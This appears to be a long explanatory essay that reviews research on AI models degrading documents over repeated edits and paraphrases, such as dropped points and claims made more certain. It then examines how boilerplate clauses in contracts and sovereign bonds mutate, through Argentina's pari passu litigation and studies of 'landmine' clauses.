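The models in the study date from March 2026 or earlier, and better ones have appeared since. GPT 5.4 scored 71.5%, while a version of GPT 4o from 16 months earlier scored 14.7%, so today's best models probably lose less than a quarter. Later benchmarks use different tasks, so they can't provide an updated figure, but their results suggest that the problem remains. *The Last Mile Is the File* (2026) tested three systems on office files. Codex fully passed 34 of 50 medium tasks, but no system fully passed any of the 50 hard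 ones. *DocOps* (2026) reports that agents performed substantially worse on tasks that required them to keep track of more steps and preserve a document's original structure.

Reversible edits to accounts and calendars also differ from the requests people make about prose. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a closer case in *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, where five AI research agents wrote long reports and then revised them in response to simulated user feedback. An AI judge compared each version with a list of points that a good report on the question should cover.

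The agents made more than 90% of the requested changes, but they also weakened or dropped 16% to 28% of the points the previous version had covered, depending on the agent. Even when asked only to change the format, such as by adding bullet points, they damaged 14% to 28% of those points. Over four rounds of feedback, the agents kept changing material that nobody had asked them to change, and they failed to preserve some of their own earlier edits. Neither more careful instructions nor a separate agent dedicated to revision fixed this.

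These agents used models that are now old, but the distinction between requested and unrequested changes still matters for a non-expert overseer, who will naturally check whether the AI system did what they asked. In this study it nearly always had, but an overseer could learn very little from that about the rest of the document.

### Claims that become more certain

An edit can keep every point in a report and still make the wording more certain. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a radiology report that mentions extra space behind the breastbone, possibly explained by chronic lung disease. A model's paraphrase presents the disease as the cause. A doctor who relied on the paraphrase might start treating a condition that the original only suggested.

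The researchers measured such changes by comparing each rewrite with its source. They gave both texts to GPT-5.4-mini, without saying which was the original, and asked which one stated its main finding with more certainty. The model answered on a five-point scale, from clearly the first text to clearly the second. The researchers then repeated the comparison with the texts in reverse order and counted the pair as a tie if the model chose a different text each time.

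In a validation test of the measure, 129 people judged a total of 240 pairs. They agreed with one another only weakly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). GPT-5.4-mini's answers had a correlation of 0.47 with the average human judgment, compared with 0.34 for a typical individual's. The model is therefore a reasonable substitute for one more human reader, but many readers would not notice some of the changes it flags, or would disagree about their direction.

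The main experiments used 397 sentences from scientific papers and 800 from radiology reports. Averaged over the tasks, five models changed the level of certainty in 30% to 49% of sentences. When asked only to paraphrase a scientific finding, they changed it 37.5% to 64% of the time. The rate reached 75% when they were asked for a news version, although a news writer might have reasons to be more direct.

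Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. This is evidence that the shifts are biased, much as Abdulhai and colleagues found that AI revisions moved student essays in a common direction. The imbalance is not simply a result of cautious sentences having more room to become confident, since on the radiology reports, models typically strengthened 25% to 30% of the uncertain sentences but weakened fewer than 16% of the certain ones.

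The bias was not universal. Llama 3.3 weakened claims more often than it strengthened them on the medical text, and GPT-5.4-nano was roughly balanced on the scientific text. The full-size GPT-5.4 changed certainty in 46% of news rewrites but increased it in only 15%, so it weakened claims about twice as often as it strengthened them. Larger models were not consistently better. Claude Opus 4.7 altered certainty in fewer news rewrites than Claude Haiku 4.5 (56% versus 75%), but GPT-5.4 did slightly worse than GPT-5.4-nano.

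Belem and colleagues then had each model paraphrase its own output five times and compared every version with the original. On the scientific sentences, most of the change happened in the first paraphrase and the rate leveled off afterward, but on the medical sentences the rate kept rising. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five, while the share that became less certain stayed roughly flat.

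If each paraphrase had strengthened 20% of the sentences not yet affected, 67% would have been more certain by the end. The medical shifts accumulated, but more slowly than they would have at that constant rate. The figures also count how many sentences changed, not by how much, so a sentence that went from "may" to "probably" and then to "is" counts only once.

The two kinds of text may differ because the radiology reports had about three times as many words expressing uncertainty, such as "suggests" and "possible". A sentence with three such words can lose them one at a time over several paraphrases, but a sentence with only one may have none left after the first. The researchers mention this difference in density as a possible contributor but did not establish that it was the cause.

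Leveling off offers an author little reassurance in either case. A scientist who accepts the first paraphrase and then asks for four more will see almost no change in certainty between the last two versions, because the important change happened at the start.

Rates were lower in longer texts. Across 500 academic abstracts, the models changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of claims, raising it 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. In full radiology findings, the rate was 2% to 5%. These results are more tentative because the researchers had to match claims between documents before comparing them and have not validated this version of the measure against human judgments.

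Telling the models to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and preserve the level of certainty reduced changes from 50.6% to 40.1% for scientific paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news versions. The instruction about certainty made increases and decreases in certainty about equally common.

That instruction seems to change the pattern from a biased shift to an undirected one. Undirected shifts grow more slowly over a long chain of edits, so the instruction should help there, but Belem and colleagues tested the prompts only on single rewrites. It would also do little for a person with one important sentence, such as a patient whose report has become too confident, because that patient isn't helped if someone else's report becomes too vague.

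### Longer chains and the broken telephone

In the children's game of telephone, players whisper a message along a line and compare the last version with the first. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) tried this with small language models in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, having them translate short English texts into another language and back, up to 100 times.

One text began as a news item about a lorry driver who was fined after his load of slabs fell off and wrecked a passing car. After 10 rounds of translation through Thai, the story said a bus had been fined. By round 50 the bus was receiving compensation instead, and by round 100 the compensation went to a small car that had hit a rock. The sum stayed at 50,000, but the currency changed from pounds to dollars. Each version reads like a possible news story, so someone who saw only the last one would have little reason to doubt it.

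The rate of loss depended heavily on the translation route. When Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) translated news items, facts disappeared over four times as fast through Thai as through French. In the most complicated chains, which used two models and four other languages, only about 5% of the original facts survived 10 rounds. So few facts were left by then that 90 more rounds only reduced the share to about 4%.

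Translation is a harsher test than tidying a lease. The researchers also had models repeatedly rephrase 30 news items, with instructions to preserve the full meaning. The texts still steadily lost factual accuracy, and the decline had not clearly leveled off by round 100. But all the models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial systems, and few people would ask a model to rephrase a document 100 times.

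The experiments are more useful for showing what affects the rate. More restrictive prompts preserved more of the facts, as did a lower *temperature*, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. At a temperature near zero, Llama lost a few facts in the first two rounds and then stayed stable, while at higher temperatures it kept drifting.

Belem and colleagues found the opposite for certainty. Removing the randomness altogether increased the rate of certainty changes by 9% to 20%, and most of the extra changes made claims more confident. The two results may be compatible. Less randomness should reduce random changes in meaning, but it won't remove a bias, because the model's most likely wording may be more confident. This suggests that making a system more predictable doesn't necessarily make it more faithful. However, nobody has tested this explanation directly, and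 the studies used different models and tasks.

### Are the losses sudden or gradual?

The studies seem to disagree about how documents go wrong. Laban and colleagues attribute about 80% or more of the loss to critical failures and explicitly reject "death by a thousand cuts". A typical document survived several round trips almost intact, then lost 10 to 30 points or more in one round trip. By the end of 20 edits, 55% of GPT 5.4's documents had had at least one such failure. Belem and colleagues, by contrast, describe small changes that accumulate over several paraphrases.

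The studies disagree largely because they could measure different things. Suppose a recipe has eight steps of 12 words each, and one step changes from "the sauce may separate" to "the sauce will separate". The steps make up 40% of the score, so each is worth 5 points. If the scoring program compares the step word by word, the change lowers the score by about 0.4 points. If it treats an altered step as completely wrong, the change lowers the score by 5 points. If it only counts the steps, the score stays the same.

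None of these comes near the 10 points needed for a critical failure. The 80% figure therefore probably leaves out most changes from "may" to "will", or counts them at a small fraction of their importance. This is an inference from the scoring method, and the researchers did not test it. They did remove whole blocks from a document and confirm that the score fell in proportion, which shows that the programs detect missing content but not that they detect a change in commitment. They also note that a program misses errors in any aspect of meaning it does not capture.

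The benchmark uses separate programs for each field, with good reason, since general-purpose similarity scores agreed only moderately with those programs. But the need for reversible edits also kept out most stylistic rewriting. A model has more chances to remove a "perhaps" when making a lease sound clearer than when splitting a ledger by expense type, where the more likely error is a misplaced entry.

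Kaliutau's experiment on scientific passages gives some idea of how often that kind of rewriting introduces small changes. The model Gemma 4 31B had to reword short passages around a protected sentence while retaining every claim and qualification. In a review of 24 rewrites, 20 showed a possible shift in meaning beyond the one Kaliutau had planted. The sample is small and comes from one model, and some of the shifts may be debatable, but the rate is far higher than the 3% in the invented example.

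Small shifts do not necessarily matter more than large failures. A system that loses a third of a ledger has done obvious harm, but nobody has measured the harm caused by changes in certainty. A consistent bias in wording may not produce a consistent bias in outcomes. Changing "may" to "will" hurts the tenant in "the landlord may charge a late fee" and helps the tenant in "the landlord may provide parking". Over a whole lease, a model that always strengthened the verbs could change many of the agreed terms while leaving the overall balance between the parties roughly the same.

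DELEGATE-52 and the paraphrasing chains also had no one approving each draft, so large failures carried over into the next edit. A tenant who read every draft would probably reject a lease with half its clauses missing, but might accept one that started the deposit deadline from "the landlord's inspection". If so, the errors that survive in approved documents will be smaller and less noticeable on average than the errors that models make. The document's meaning could then shift mainly through small changes, even when most of the model's errors are large.

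## How standard contract clauses mutate: the pari passu case

Commercial contracts contain many small wording changes that nobody questioned until years after they were approved. The best-studied example is a few words about payment in the pari passu clause of bonds that Argentina began selling in 1994. Those words helped a group of investors win a case over roughly $1.33 billion in unpaid debt, and legal scholars still disagree about whether anyone meant them to matter.

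### Contracts made from earlier contracts

A lawyer who drafts a new bond contract from an old one changes the names, dates, amounts and whatever else the new deal requires. The next lawyer may start from that new contract. Over decades, this produces a draft chain in which every version is a signed contract and each editor may know nothing about the earlier editors.

Much of the copied text is *boilerplate*, standard language that passes from one deal to the next with little or no negotiation. Copying it saves time. It is also often safer than writing a new phrase, because long use across many deals exposes hidden defects that no single drafter would pay to look for. *The Limits of Expanded Choice* (Goetz and Scott, 1985) compares this process to drug testing.

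Repetition can also strip a phrase of its meaning, which Goetz and Scott call *rote usage*. A seal could once make an otherwise unenforceable promise binding. Standard forms then began to describe ordinary contracts, which were enforceable anyway, as "signed and sealed". Nobody removed the words, because they seemed harmless and deleting them carried a small risk. As a result, the few people who still needed a seal to make a promise binding could no longer rely on those words to show that they meant it.

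*Encrustation* is the build-up of legal jargon around a phrase until the phrase is hard to understand. Suppose a lease says the tenant must pay the rent monthly. After several careful lawyers have revised it, the tenant must "pay, discharge and satisfy the rent, ratably and in due course, monthly". None of the lawyers wanted to change the deal, but a later reader may well wonder what "ratably" requires.

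Rote usage makes encrustation more likely, because people who don't remember what a clause is for have little reason to stop a colleague from adding to it. *Variation in Boilerplate* (Choi, Gulati and Scott, 2017) describes drafters who tinker with clauses whose function they don't know, and clients who don't check the edits because they include those clauses only to match everyone else. Such a client is in much the same position as the tenant with the AI-drafted lease, except that the client's own lawyer may not understand the clause either.

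A variation that arises in this way, without a decision to change the meaning, is a *mutation*. It may still change the legal effect.

The number of mutations seems to depend on how law firms organize their copying. *Investigating the Contract Production Process* (Choi, Scott and Gulati, 2021) compares government bonds under English and New York law after 2009. That year, leading British and American lawyers urged their colleagues to add a few words to the clause that says which law governs the bond, so that it would also cover matters such as fraud claims. Large British firms have research departments and agree on wording through industry committees, while in New York individual partners tend to adapt their own earlier contracts.

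The English-law bonds quickly adopted nearly identical wording and lost superfluous phrases relative to the New York bonds. Courts in both places read contracts in broadly similar ways, so the drafting process is a plausible cause of the difference, although the two groups of firms may differ in other ways.

### Sovereign bonds and holdout creditors

A *sovereign bond* is a tradable promise by a national government to repay borrowed money with interest. When a company cannot pay its debts, a bankruptcy court can decide who gets what, but countries have no such court. A government struggling to pay its debts instead proposes a *restructuring*, in which creditors swap their old bonds for new ones that pay less. A *holdout creditor* refuses the swap, keeps the old bond and demands full payment.

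Suppose a country owes 100 investors $1 million each and can afford to pay $40 million. If all the investors accept 40 cents on the dollar, each gets $400,000. But a single investor who refuses may eventually get the full $1 million, provided most of the others accept. If too many refuse, the restructuring collapses. Governments therefore threaten to pay holdouts nothing.

A government's freedom to carry out that threat may depend on the *pari passu* clause (Latin for "with equal step"), in which it promises that a bond will rank equally with its other debts. The promise has an obvious use in a corporate bankruptcy, where rank determines the order of payment, but it is much less clear what equal rank requires of a country. On a narrow reading, the clause only stops the government from creating a class of debt with a higher legal rank. On a broad reading, it also stops the government from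 paying some creditors while ignoring others of the same rank.

Choi and colleagues sort the clauses into four variants. "Rank Equally" is the oldest, and the others developed from it.

| Variant | Words that set it apart | Holdout risk before the ruling | Holdout risk after the ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank Equally | "pari passu with all other" foreign debt | Low | Low |
| Rank Equally in Payment | "pari passu in right of payment" | Medium | High |
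| Pay Equally | payable "equally and ratably" | High | High |
| Mandatory Law | any of the above, "except as subject to provisions of mandatory law" | Lowest | Lowest |

The researchers assigned the risk levels themselves, assuming that a court takes every difference in wording seriously. The Mandatory Law variant has the lowest risk because the country could change its own law to forbid payments to holdouts.

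The differences between these variants matter when a government pays the creditors who accepted a swap and skips the rest. "Pay Equally" seems to rule this out, and "Rank Equally" arguably permits it. The effect of "in right of payment" was unclear until a court had to decide.

### NML v. Argentina

In December 2001, Argentina's president suspended payments on more than $80 billion of foreign debt. In 2005 the country offered creditors new bonds at 25 to 29 cents on the dollar, and creditors exchanged about three-quarters of the eligible debt. Its legislature put pressure on holdouts with the "Lock Law", which barred the government from reopening the offer or settling with them. Argentina suspended that law to make a second offer in 2010, which brought the restructured share of the defaulted debt to over 91%. It made its payments on the new bonds on time but paid nothing to creditors who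 still held the old ones.

The remaining creditors included individuals as well as hedge funds, some of which had bought the old bonds long after the default. One fund, NML Capital, sued along with several others, relying on a pari passu clause with two sentences. In the first, the bonds would "rank pari passu without any preference among themselves". In the second, Argentina's "payment obligations" under the bonds would "rank at least equally" with its other foreign debt. Choi and colleagues count this clause as "Rank Equally in Payment", although it lacks the exact phrase "in right of payment".

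Argentina argued that the clause protected only a bond's legal rank, and that the market had understood it this way for over 50 years. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, rejected the argument in *NML Capital, Ltd. v. Republic of Argentina* (2012). It quoted Argentina's own statement in its brief that "no one knows what the clause really means", and similar statements by several commentators, including Choi and Gulati.

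Because the clause had no settled meaning, the court relied on its wording. It reasoned that the clause's two sentences should have different effects. The sentence about ranking stops Argentina from issuing debt that outranks the bonds. The sentence about payment obligations stops it from paying other bonds while leaving these unpaid. Even if a drafter had added "payment" only for emphasis, the word now gave investors a right worth a great deal of money.

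The trial court had ordered Argentina to pay the holdouts proportionally whenever it paid the new bondholders, but even this order was ambiguous. Suppose Argentina owed the new bondholders $100,000 in interest and paid all of it. The order could mean that it must also pay the holdouts 100% of what it owed them, about $1.33 billion, because the default had made the entire principal due at once. But if $100,000 was 1% of everything outstanding on the new bonds, the order could mean 1% of the holdouts' claims, or about $13.3 million. The appeals court could not tell which reading was right and sent the formula back for clarification.

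The orders were hard to evade because they also covered banks that handled Argentina's payments. According to Kahan and Leshem's *Sovereign Debt and Moral Hazard* (2021), Argentina could pay both groups or neither, and it chose neither, which led to a second default in 2014. After the 2015 election, President Macri's government agreed to pay the holdouts close to the full amount.

The wording was not the only reason Argentina lost. The Second Circuit held that the Lock Law and similar measures broke the promise even on Argentina's narrow reading. It left open whether paying one creditor but not another would always be a breach. In December 2016, the trial judge explained in a related case that Argentina's misbehavior had also influenced the original order.

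But until then, drafters had good reason to think a single word could be decisive. Choi and colleagues point to a 2013 opinion in which the appeals court wrote that the clause's "particular language" had "dictated a certain result", and that countries and lenders could draft different clauses. This gave the researchers an unusual chance to see which differences in wording the drafters would defend.

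### Rational design and random mutation

Under the *rational design* model, experienced parties choose their words to express the deal they want, so different words reflect different deals. Courts usually presume this when they interpret commercial contracts. Under the *random mutation* model, differences in wording come mostly from uncoordinated tinkering. "Random" here means that nobody planned a change in meaning, not that every possible change is equally likely.

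The models make different predictions about how drafters should respond to a surprising ruling. Suppose a country had chosen "in right of payment" because it wanted a medium risk of holdouts. The ruling made that wording riskier, so the country should add words that restore the medium level, for example by letting holdouts demand equal payment only if the government behaves opportunistically. Countries with the other variants should keep them, because the ruling did not reinterpret them.

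If the variants are accidents, no country has a reason to defend its own. Once somebody organizes a change, all the countries should move to a single version, most likely the original.

Choi and colleagues tested these predictions on 691 bond offerings by 90 governments between June 2011 and December 2016. They included only bonds under foreign law, such as New York or English law, because a country can rewrite the terms of bonds under its own law.

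| Variant | Rational design predicts | Random mutation predicts | Share of offerings in 2011 | 2014 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank Equally | No change | Growth | 22.6% | 26.0% | 69.4% |
| Rank Equally in Payment | New words to restore medium risk | Decline | 30.2% | 31.3% | 8.3% |
| Mandatory Law | No change | Decline | 47.2% | 41.2% | 21.5% |
| Pay Equally | No change | Decline | 0.0% | 1.5% | 0.8% |

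Most of the movement came after October 2014, when lawyers and officials held several meetings about reforming the clause. ("Pay Equally" was too rare throughout to support a conclusion.)

The decline of "in right of payment" fits random mutation but does not prove it. A country could have chosen those words deliberately, watched Argentina's troubles, and decided it wanted less risk. The decline of the Mandatory Law variant is harder to explain this way, since that variant already carried the lowest risk and the ruling had not affected it. Twelve governments removed the exception anyway, which by itself exposed them to more risk from holdouts.

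The researchers found further evidence in the period before the meetings. Few governments had changed the core of the clause by then, but some had added a statement that it did not require proportional payments, or had warned investors about the ruling. Governments that had recently defaulted, such as Greece, Ecuador and Ukraine, were more likely to do this, although none used the payment wording. They apparently feared that a court might read the other variants the same way. But only 14 governments made any change in this period, so the estimates are imprecise.

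Before the meetings, "in right of payment" appeared in 13.5% of offerings by new borrowers (governments that had sold no such bonds in the previous few years) and in 32.9% of other offerings. After the meetings, the two groups used "Rank Equally" at almost identical rates (58.0% and 58.1%). If new borrowers had simply preferred a lower risk, the groups should have continued to differ. Choi and colleagues think new borrowers had more freedom at first because they had no old bonds whose meaning a new clause might call into question.

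### The case for deliberate differences

Kahan and Leshem argue that a borrower might want an uncertain clause to limit *moral hazard*, the temptation to take risks when someone else will bear part of the loss. If a country can shed its debts easily after a failure, it has less reason to avoid risky policies, and lenders will lend it less in the first place.

The clause affects how cheaply a country can shed those debts. Suppose an investor owns a bond with a face value of $100, and the country offers $30 for it. A holdout gets $100 if a court reads the clause broadly and nothing if it doesn't. With a 10% chance of a broad reading, holding out is worth $10 on average, and the investor should take the $30. With a 50% chance it is worth $50, and the investor should refuse. (The example ignores legal costs and the chance that the country pays nobody.)

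In the full model, a country and its lenders first agree on a loan and on the probability that a court will read the clause broadly. The country then chooses a safe or a risky policy. If the policy fails, the country negotiates with creditors who do not know how much it can afford to pay. A stronger clause encourages more of them to hold out, which makes failure more expensive for the country. Because the country foresees this, it chooses safer policies and can borrow more. But a stronger clause also leads to more costly defaults, so the strongest wording is not always the best. Different countries could reasonably want different odds of a broad reading, which variants of the clause could provide.

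The mechanism works only if creditors are quite uncertain about how much the country can pay. If they can estimate this closely, their demands determine whether the country never defaults or is certain to default whenever a court reads the clause broadly.

This is a mathematical argument about what parties could gain from varying the clause. It does not establish that any drafter had this in mind, and it fits poorly with the move to a single version after 2014, because a government that had carefully chosen its odds would have had to give them up. Still, the argument undermines the common inference that a clause nobody can explain must be an accident.

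*Black Hole Apparitions* (Bernstein, 2017) gives more ordinary reasons why sensible parties might keep a vague or apparently useless term. They may expect to know more when a problem arises, or think the problem too unlikely to be worth negotiating over. They may also worry that asking to change a familiar clause will make them look litigious and prompt the other side to make its own demands.

Lawyers' testimony is not decisive either. Many of the lawyers Choi and colleagues interviewed considered the differences between pari passu clauses largely meaningless. *The Form Is Copy-and-Pasted, and So Is Everything Else* summarizes other interviews, by Chowdhury, Chudkowski and Gulati, which suggest that lawyers reuse contract language mindlessly and mostly do not read the relevant cases. Those interviews came from research on clauses that already looked problematic, so they may make drafting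 in general seem more careless than it is.

Lawyers can also be wrong about their own work. Weidemaier, Scott and Gulati, in *Origin Myths, Contracts, and the Hunt for Pari Passu*, found that the stories lawyers told about the clause were wrong about its origin and often wrongly portrayed lawyers as doing little more than rote copying.

### Pressure from the IMF

Another explanation is that governments did care about their variants but gave way to the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble. Holdouts threatened the IMF's customary position of being repaid before other creditors. The IMF favored "Rank Equally" and published reports on how many countries had adopted the recommended language.

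Choi and colleagues reply that if the IMF wanted to reduce the risk from holdouts, it had no reason to push 12 governments to give up the safest variant. They concede that this reply fails if the IMF simply wanted everyone to use the same clause.

They also looked for signs of resistance. A government that wanted more holdout risk than the IMF would allow could have raised it elsewhere in the contract, perhaps by extending the promise of equal rank from foreign bonds to all its "obligations", which might include pensions and salaries. But of 24 governments that changed the core of a clause other than "Rank Equally", 22 took further steps against holdouts, such as limiting the promise to foreign debt or stating that it did not require proportional payments.

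The replies partly weaken each other. Only 10 governments changed from the payment wording, so at least 14 of the 24 must have started with the Mandatory Law exception. Nearly all the governments that removed the exception therefore seem to have added some other protection in the same contract, so their overall risk may not have risen.

Governments might also have copied a recommended clause whole, including its extra protections as well as its core. The further steps would then be weak evidence of what each government wanted.

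The strongest remaining evidence is the uniformity of the clauses. Governments gave up both riskier and safer wording, and left little sign that they had tried to keep either. This would be expected if the differences had never meant much to them, but also if they cared about the differences and cared more about having the same clause as everyone else.

### How far the result extends

A single clause can show that a difference in wording may have a large legal effect even when many experienced users think it has none. But litigated clauses like this one are a poor guide to how often that happens. Gulati (2017), in a blog post also titled *Variation in Boilerplate*, favors random mutation as the explanation for such variation but admits bias, and notes that these bonds rarely end up in court. Odd wording may last longer when courts don't test it.

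Two of the three researchers helped organize one of the October 2014 meetings, at Columbia Law School, to ask why lawyers had not revised the clause. They acknowledge that the meeting may have helped coordinate the change they were studying. This does not explain why governments gave up their old variants so readily, but it makes the timing less natural than it looks.

Choi and colleagues also considered whether the case was a fluke because the New York judges had put unusual weight on the word "payment". They looked at another part of the clause, the list of debts with which the bond ranks equally. Some clauses covered only "external indebtedness", others all "indebtedness", and others all "obligations". Lawyers widely accept that these terms mean different things, yet after October 2014 this part of the clause also converged on the original, narrowest version. This suggests that drafters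 can be indifferent even to a distinction they understand. But if governments were copying a recommended clause whole, this second change is not independent evidence.

Copying also changes standard text in merger agreements. Researchers can trace a standard paragraph back through the earlier agreements it came from, then follow its other descendants forward. Within a few generations, the descendants become less and less like the original and one another. Small additions and deletions build up even in paragraphs that are supposed to stay the same from deal to deal. The pari passu clause is therefore probably not unusual in having several versions.

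These family trees record changes in wording but don't show which ones affect meaning. Bond disputes have revealed some of the edits that matter, and *Contractual Landmines* (Scott, Choi and Gulati, 2024) describes altered language that goes unnoticed until one side can use it.

Scholars also debate whether clauses in merger agreements arise by design or by accident. Choi, Gulati and their co-authors asked whether clauses that exclude "consequential damages" were intelligent design or "alien vomit". West (2024) agrees that the latter phrase fits some of these clauses. But West, who writes as a practitioner, complains that scholars usually watch lawyers from a distance and guess at their reasons. Choi and Gulati did better by interviewing some of the lawyers who negotiate the clauses, but West thinks they still did not fully understand what they saw.

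Arbitration institutions, which run private alternatives to courts, publish standard clauses for other people's contracts. Drahozal (2024), in *Third-Party Boilerplate Providers and Contractual Black Holes*, argues that such clauses should be less likely to lose their meaning, and that the institution is more likely to revise them after a mistaken court decision. No comparable institution was responsible for the pari passu clause, so nobody had the job of noticing that the word "payment" appeared in one version but not another.

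## Accidental errors and deliberate changes in bond contracts

Argentina's defeat over its pari passu clause led researchers to ask how many other clauses in government bonds could cause similar trouble. In *Contractual Landmines*, Scott and colleagues describe 17 such clauses, which they call *landmines* because the danger stays hidden until a dispute. Some look like mistakes and others like quiet attempts to gain an advantage, and the researchers tried to tell them apart.

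### How the researchers found the landmines

The researchers followed debt negotiations for about a decade, in countries including Greece, Cyprus, Ukraine, Zambia and Sri Lanka, and noted odd wording that people argued about. They counted a clause if at least one party had used it to demand better financial terms. This is a sensible way to find wording that matters, but it misses clauses that nobody has yet thought to exploit.

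They then sent the list to 31 leading lawyers in the field and asked how such clauses arise and why they sometimes persist. The lawyers knew of other examples, which would bring the total to more than 40.

Finally, the researchers looked for the original 17 landmines in the contracts for 100 randomly chosen government or government-backed bonds from 2020 to 2022. Every contract had at least one, and the average was nine.

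Those figures are less alarming than they sound, because about half of the average nine landmines per contract come from wording that has become standard. The pari passu clause counts as a landmine even in its revised form, and all 100 contracts contained it. Four other landmines each appeared in at least 85% of the contracts. Together, these five account for about 4.6 of the nine.

### The power to correct errors

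A bond contract needs a way to fix a typo without asking thousands of investors to vote. The usual clause gives this power to a trustee, who acts for the bondholders. A bond that Zambia issued in 2012 had a different version of this clause.

| Question | Usual clause | Zambia's 2012 bond |
|---|---|---|
| Who can agree to a change? | The trustee | "the Issuer and the Principal Paying Agent" |
| Which errors can they correct? | "a manifest error" | "any manifest or proven error or any other defective provision" |
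| Who judges whether some other change would harm bondholders? | The trustee | The issuer, in its "sole opinion" |

The issuer is Zambia's government, and the paying agent handles its payments to investors. Suppose the bond paid 8% interest and the government announced that, in its opinion, cutting it to 4% would not materially harm bondholders. A court might well reject this, but investors would have to sue to find out, whereas a trustee could simply have refused. The edit works much like the words "as the landlord determines" in the deposit clause.

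Scott and colleagues doubt that this was a mistake, because the wording is too specific and clear. They think someone on the government's side changed the standard form on purpose, while the *underwriters*, the banks that sell the bonds to investors, paid no attention to the implications. The clause appeared in 20% of a sample of bonds from 1990 to 1995 and in 67% of those from 2020 to 2022. One of the lawyers had assumed that drafters would grant such discretion only in one or two unusual cases, and was "flabbergasted" to hear how many bonds had the clause.

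The Ukrainian bonds the researchers checked that were issued from 2002 to 2014 all gave the trustee a say in the decision. In the next one they checked, from 2018, the government alone could decide. Russia had invaded in 2014, and Ukraine may have wanted more flexibility once a default seemed more likely.

But Ukraine also had new underwriters, with new lawyers. The researchers reply that neither the underwriters nor the lawyers had an obvious reason to push for a clause that hurts investors. Another possible explanation is that the new bonds had no trustee, since the 2018 clause refers to an "Agency Agreement" where the earlier ones referred to a trust deed. The power would then have had to go to somebody else, and the drafters may have used a standard form for such bonds.

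### Cross-default and negative pledge clauses

A *cross-default clause* lets bondholders treat a default on a country's other debts as a default on their own bond. It gives them an early warning that the country may be running out of money. Drafters usually limit it to similar debts, such as foreign-currency bonds that trade on an exchange, but in some contracts it covers any of the country's "unsecured or public debt".

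Scott and colleagues give the example of a firefighter whose government withholds some pay during a disciplinary dispute. This has no effect on the country's bonds under the narrow clause, but under the broad one the missing pay could count as a default. Holders of 25% of a billion-dollar bond could then typically demand immediate repayment.

The government doesn't want this, and neither do most bondholders, because a rush for repayment could ruin a country that would otherwise have paid them. Activist investors who want to disrupt a restructuring would probably benefit. But they arrive only when a country is close to default, so they cannot have negotiated for the wording, and the researchers conclude that the wording was an accident.

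Kahan and Leshem's argument about moral hazard is a possible reply, since a clause that makes default more dangerous might encourage a country to choose safer policies. Scott and colleagues answer that countries already try hard, sometimes too hard, to avoid default. They add that underwriters who want to close a deal quickly are unlikely to care how the country behaves years later.

In a *negative pledge clause*, the borrower promises not to give another lender collateral without also "securing the Bonds equally and ratably". This is reasonable for a company, because if it pledges a factory to a bank and then goes bankrupt, the bondholders can share in the proceeds of selling the factory. But a country cannot go through bankruptcy, and foreign creditors cannot seize a port inside its borders, so it is unclear what bondholders would gain from an equal claim on a port the country had pledged.

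The question could matter if a country in crisis needed an emergency loan from a foreign central bank that was legally required to take collateral. Most bondholders would welcome the loan, but an activist could threaten to sue over it.

Many practitioners believe that lawyers took this clause from corporate contracts when they built the modern template for government bonds in the early 1990s. If so, comparing the clause with its source would reveal little, because the important change was the kind of borrower, not the wording.

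### Specialists and novices

The researchers sort the landmines into four categories according to how they think each one arose.

| Category | Number | Proposed origin | Range of frequencies, 1990–95 | Range of frequencies, 2020–22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subversive accretions (such as manifest error) | 8 | Specialists add wording that helps the country, or leave a helpful error alone | 8–47% | 22–67% |
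| Periodic errors (such as cross-default) | 3 | Lawyers who are new to government bonds make a mistake that hurts the country | 26–48% | 3–42% |
| Innovation errors | 3 | Drafters introduce a new clause that is faulty or conflicts with an old one | Not compared | 86% and 99% for two of the three |
| Historical holdovers (such as negative pledge) | 3 | Lawyers carried over unsuitable terms when they built the modern template | 72–99% | 85–100% |

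This scheme depends on the claim that two groups draft the contracts. A small group of specialists, whom the researchers call "gurus", handle both bond issues and negotiations for countries that can't pay their debts, so they know which words matter in a crisis. A larger group of "novices" handle only bond issues. Some novices are senior lawyers with long experience of corporate deals, who may feel confident enough to alter a clause that a junior lawyer would be afraid to change.

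The drafting process also favors the country. The underwriters' lawyers send a standard form, the country's lawyers propose changes, and the underwriters' lawyers review them. The underwriters mainly want to sell the bonds quickly, and the investors have no lawyer. A specialist working for the country can therefore add wording that helps it and remove wording that hurts it without much resistance.

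About a third of the lawyers explicitly described a market divided in this way, and the comments of another third were consistent with it. But the researchers had chosen these lawyers from lists of people involved in major reforms of the market, so they were all specialists. They had some interest in blaming mistakes on less experienced colleagues, and the study did not include those colleagues' accounts.

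The specialists also resisted the suggestion that they slipped in favorable wording. One said the most they had seen was a lawyer who "won't fight hard to correct language that benefits his client". Another described some odd wording as an honest compromise. In one negotiation, a country's attorney general was unsure whether New York law could govern the question of whether the country had properly authorized its own borrowing, while the underwriters' lawyers wanted New York law to cover everything. They agreed on New York law for everything except "authorization and execution", a vague phrase that both sides accepted so that the deal could go ahead.

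### How the categories changed over time

Scott and colleagues compared the recent contracts with 75 from 1990 to 1995 to see which landmines had spread. Seven of the eight subversive accretions had become more common. The statistical evidence for an increase was clear for four and weaker for a fifth. All three historical holdovers were common in both periods.

Two of the three periodic errors became much rarer. The overbroad cross-default clause fell from 26% to 11% of contracts, and a similar error in the negative pledge clause fell from 31% to 3%. One would expect these declines if specialists were removing the errors that hurt their clients.

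The equivalent error in the pari passu clause barely declined, from 48% to 42%, perhaps because fixing one part of a clause can disturb another, as happened in Mexico's contracts. By 2015 Mexico had added a sentence to its clause to rule out claims like those against Argentina. The new version also dropped a reference to the definition of "public external indebtedness", which the repair did not require, even though Mexico had used the same two law firms for 20 years. The omission may be harmless if the definition still appears elsewhere in the contract and a court would apply it.

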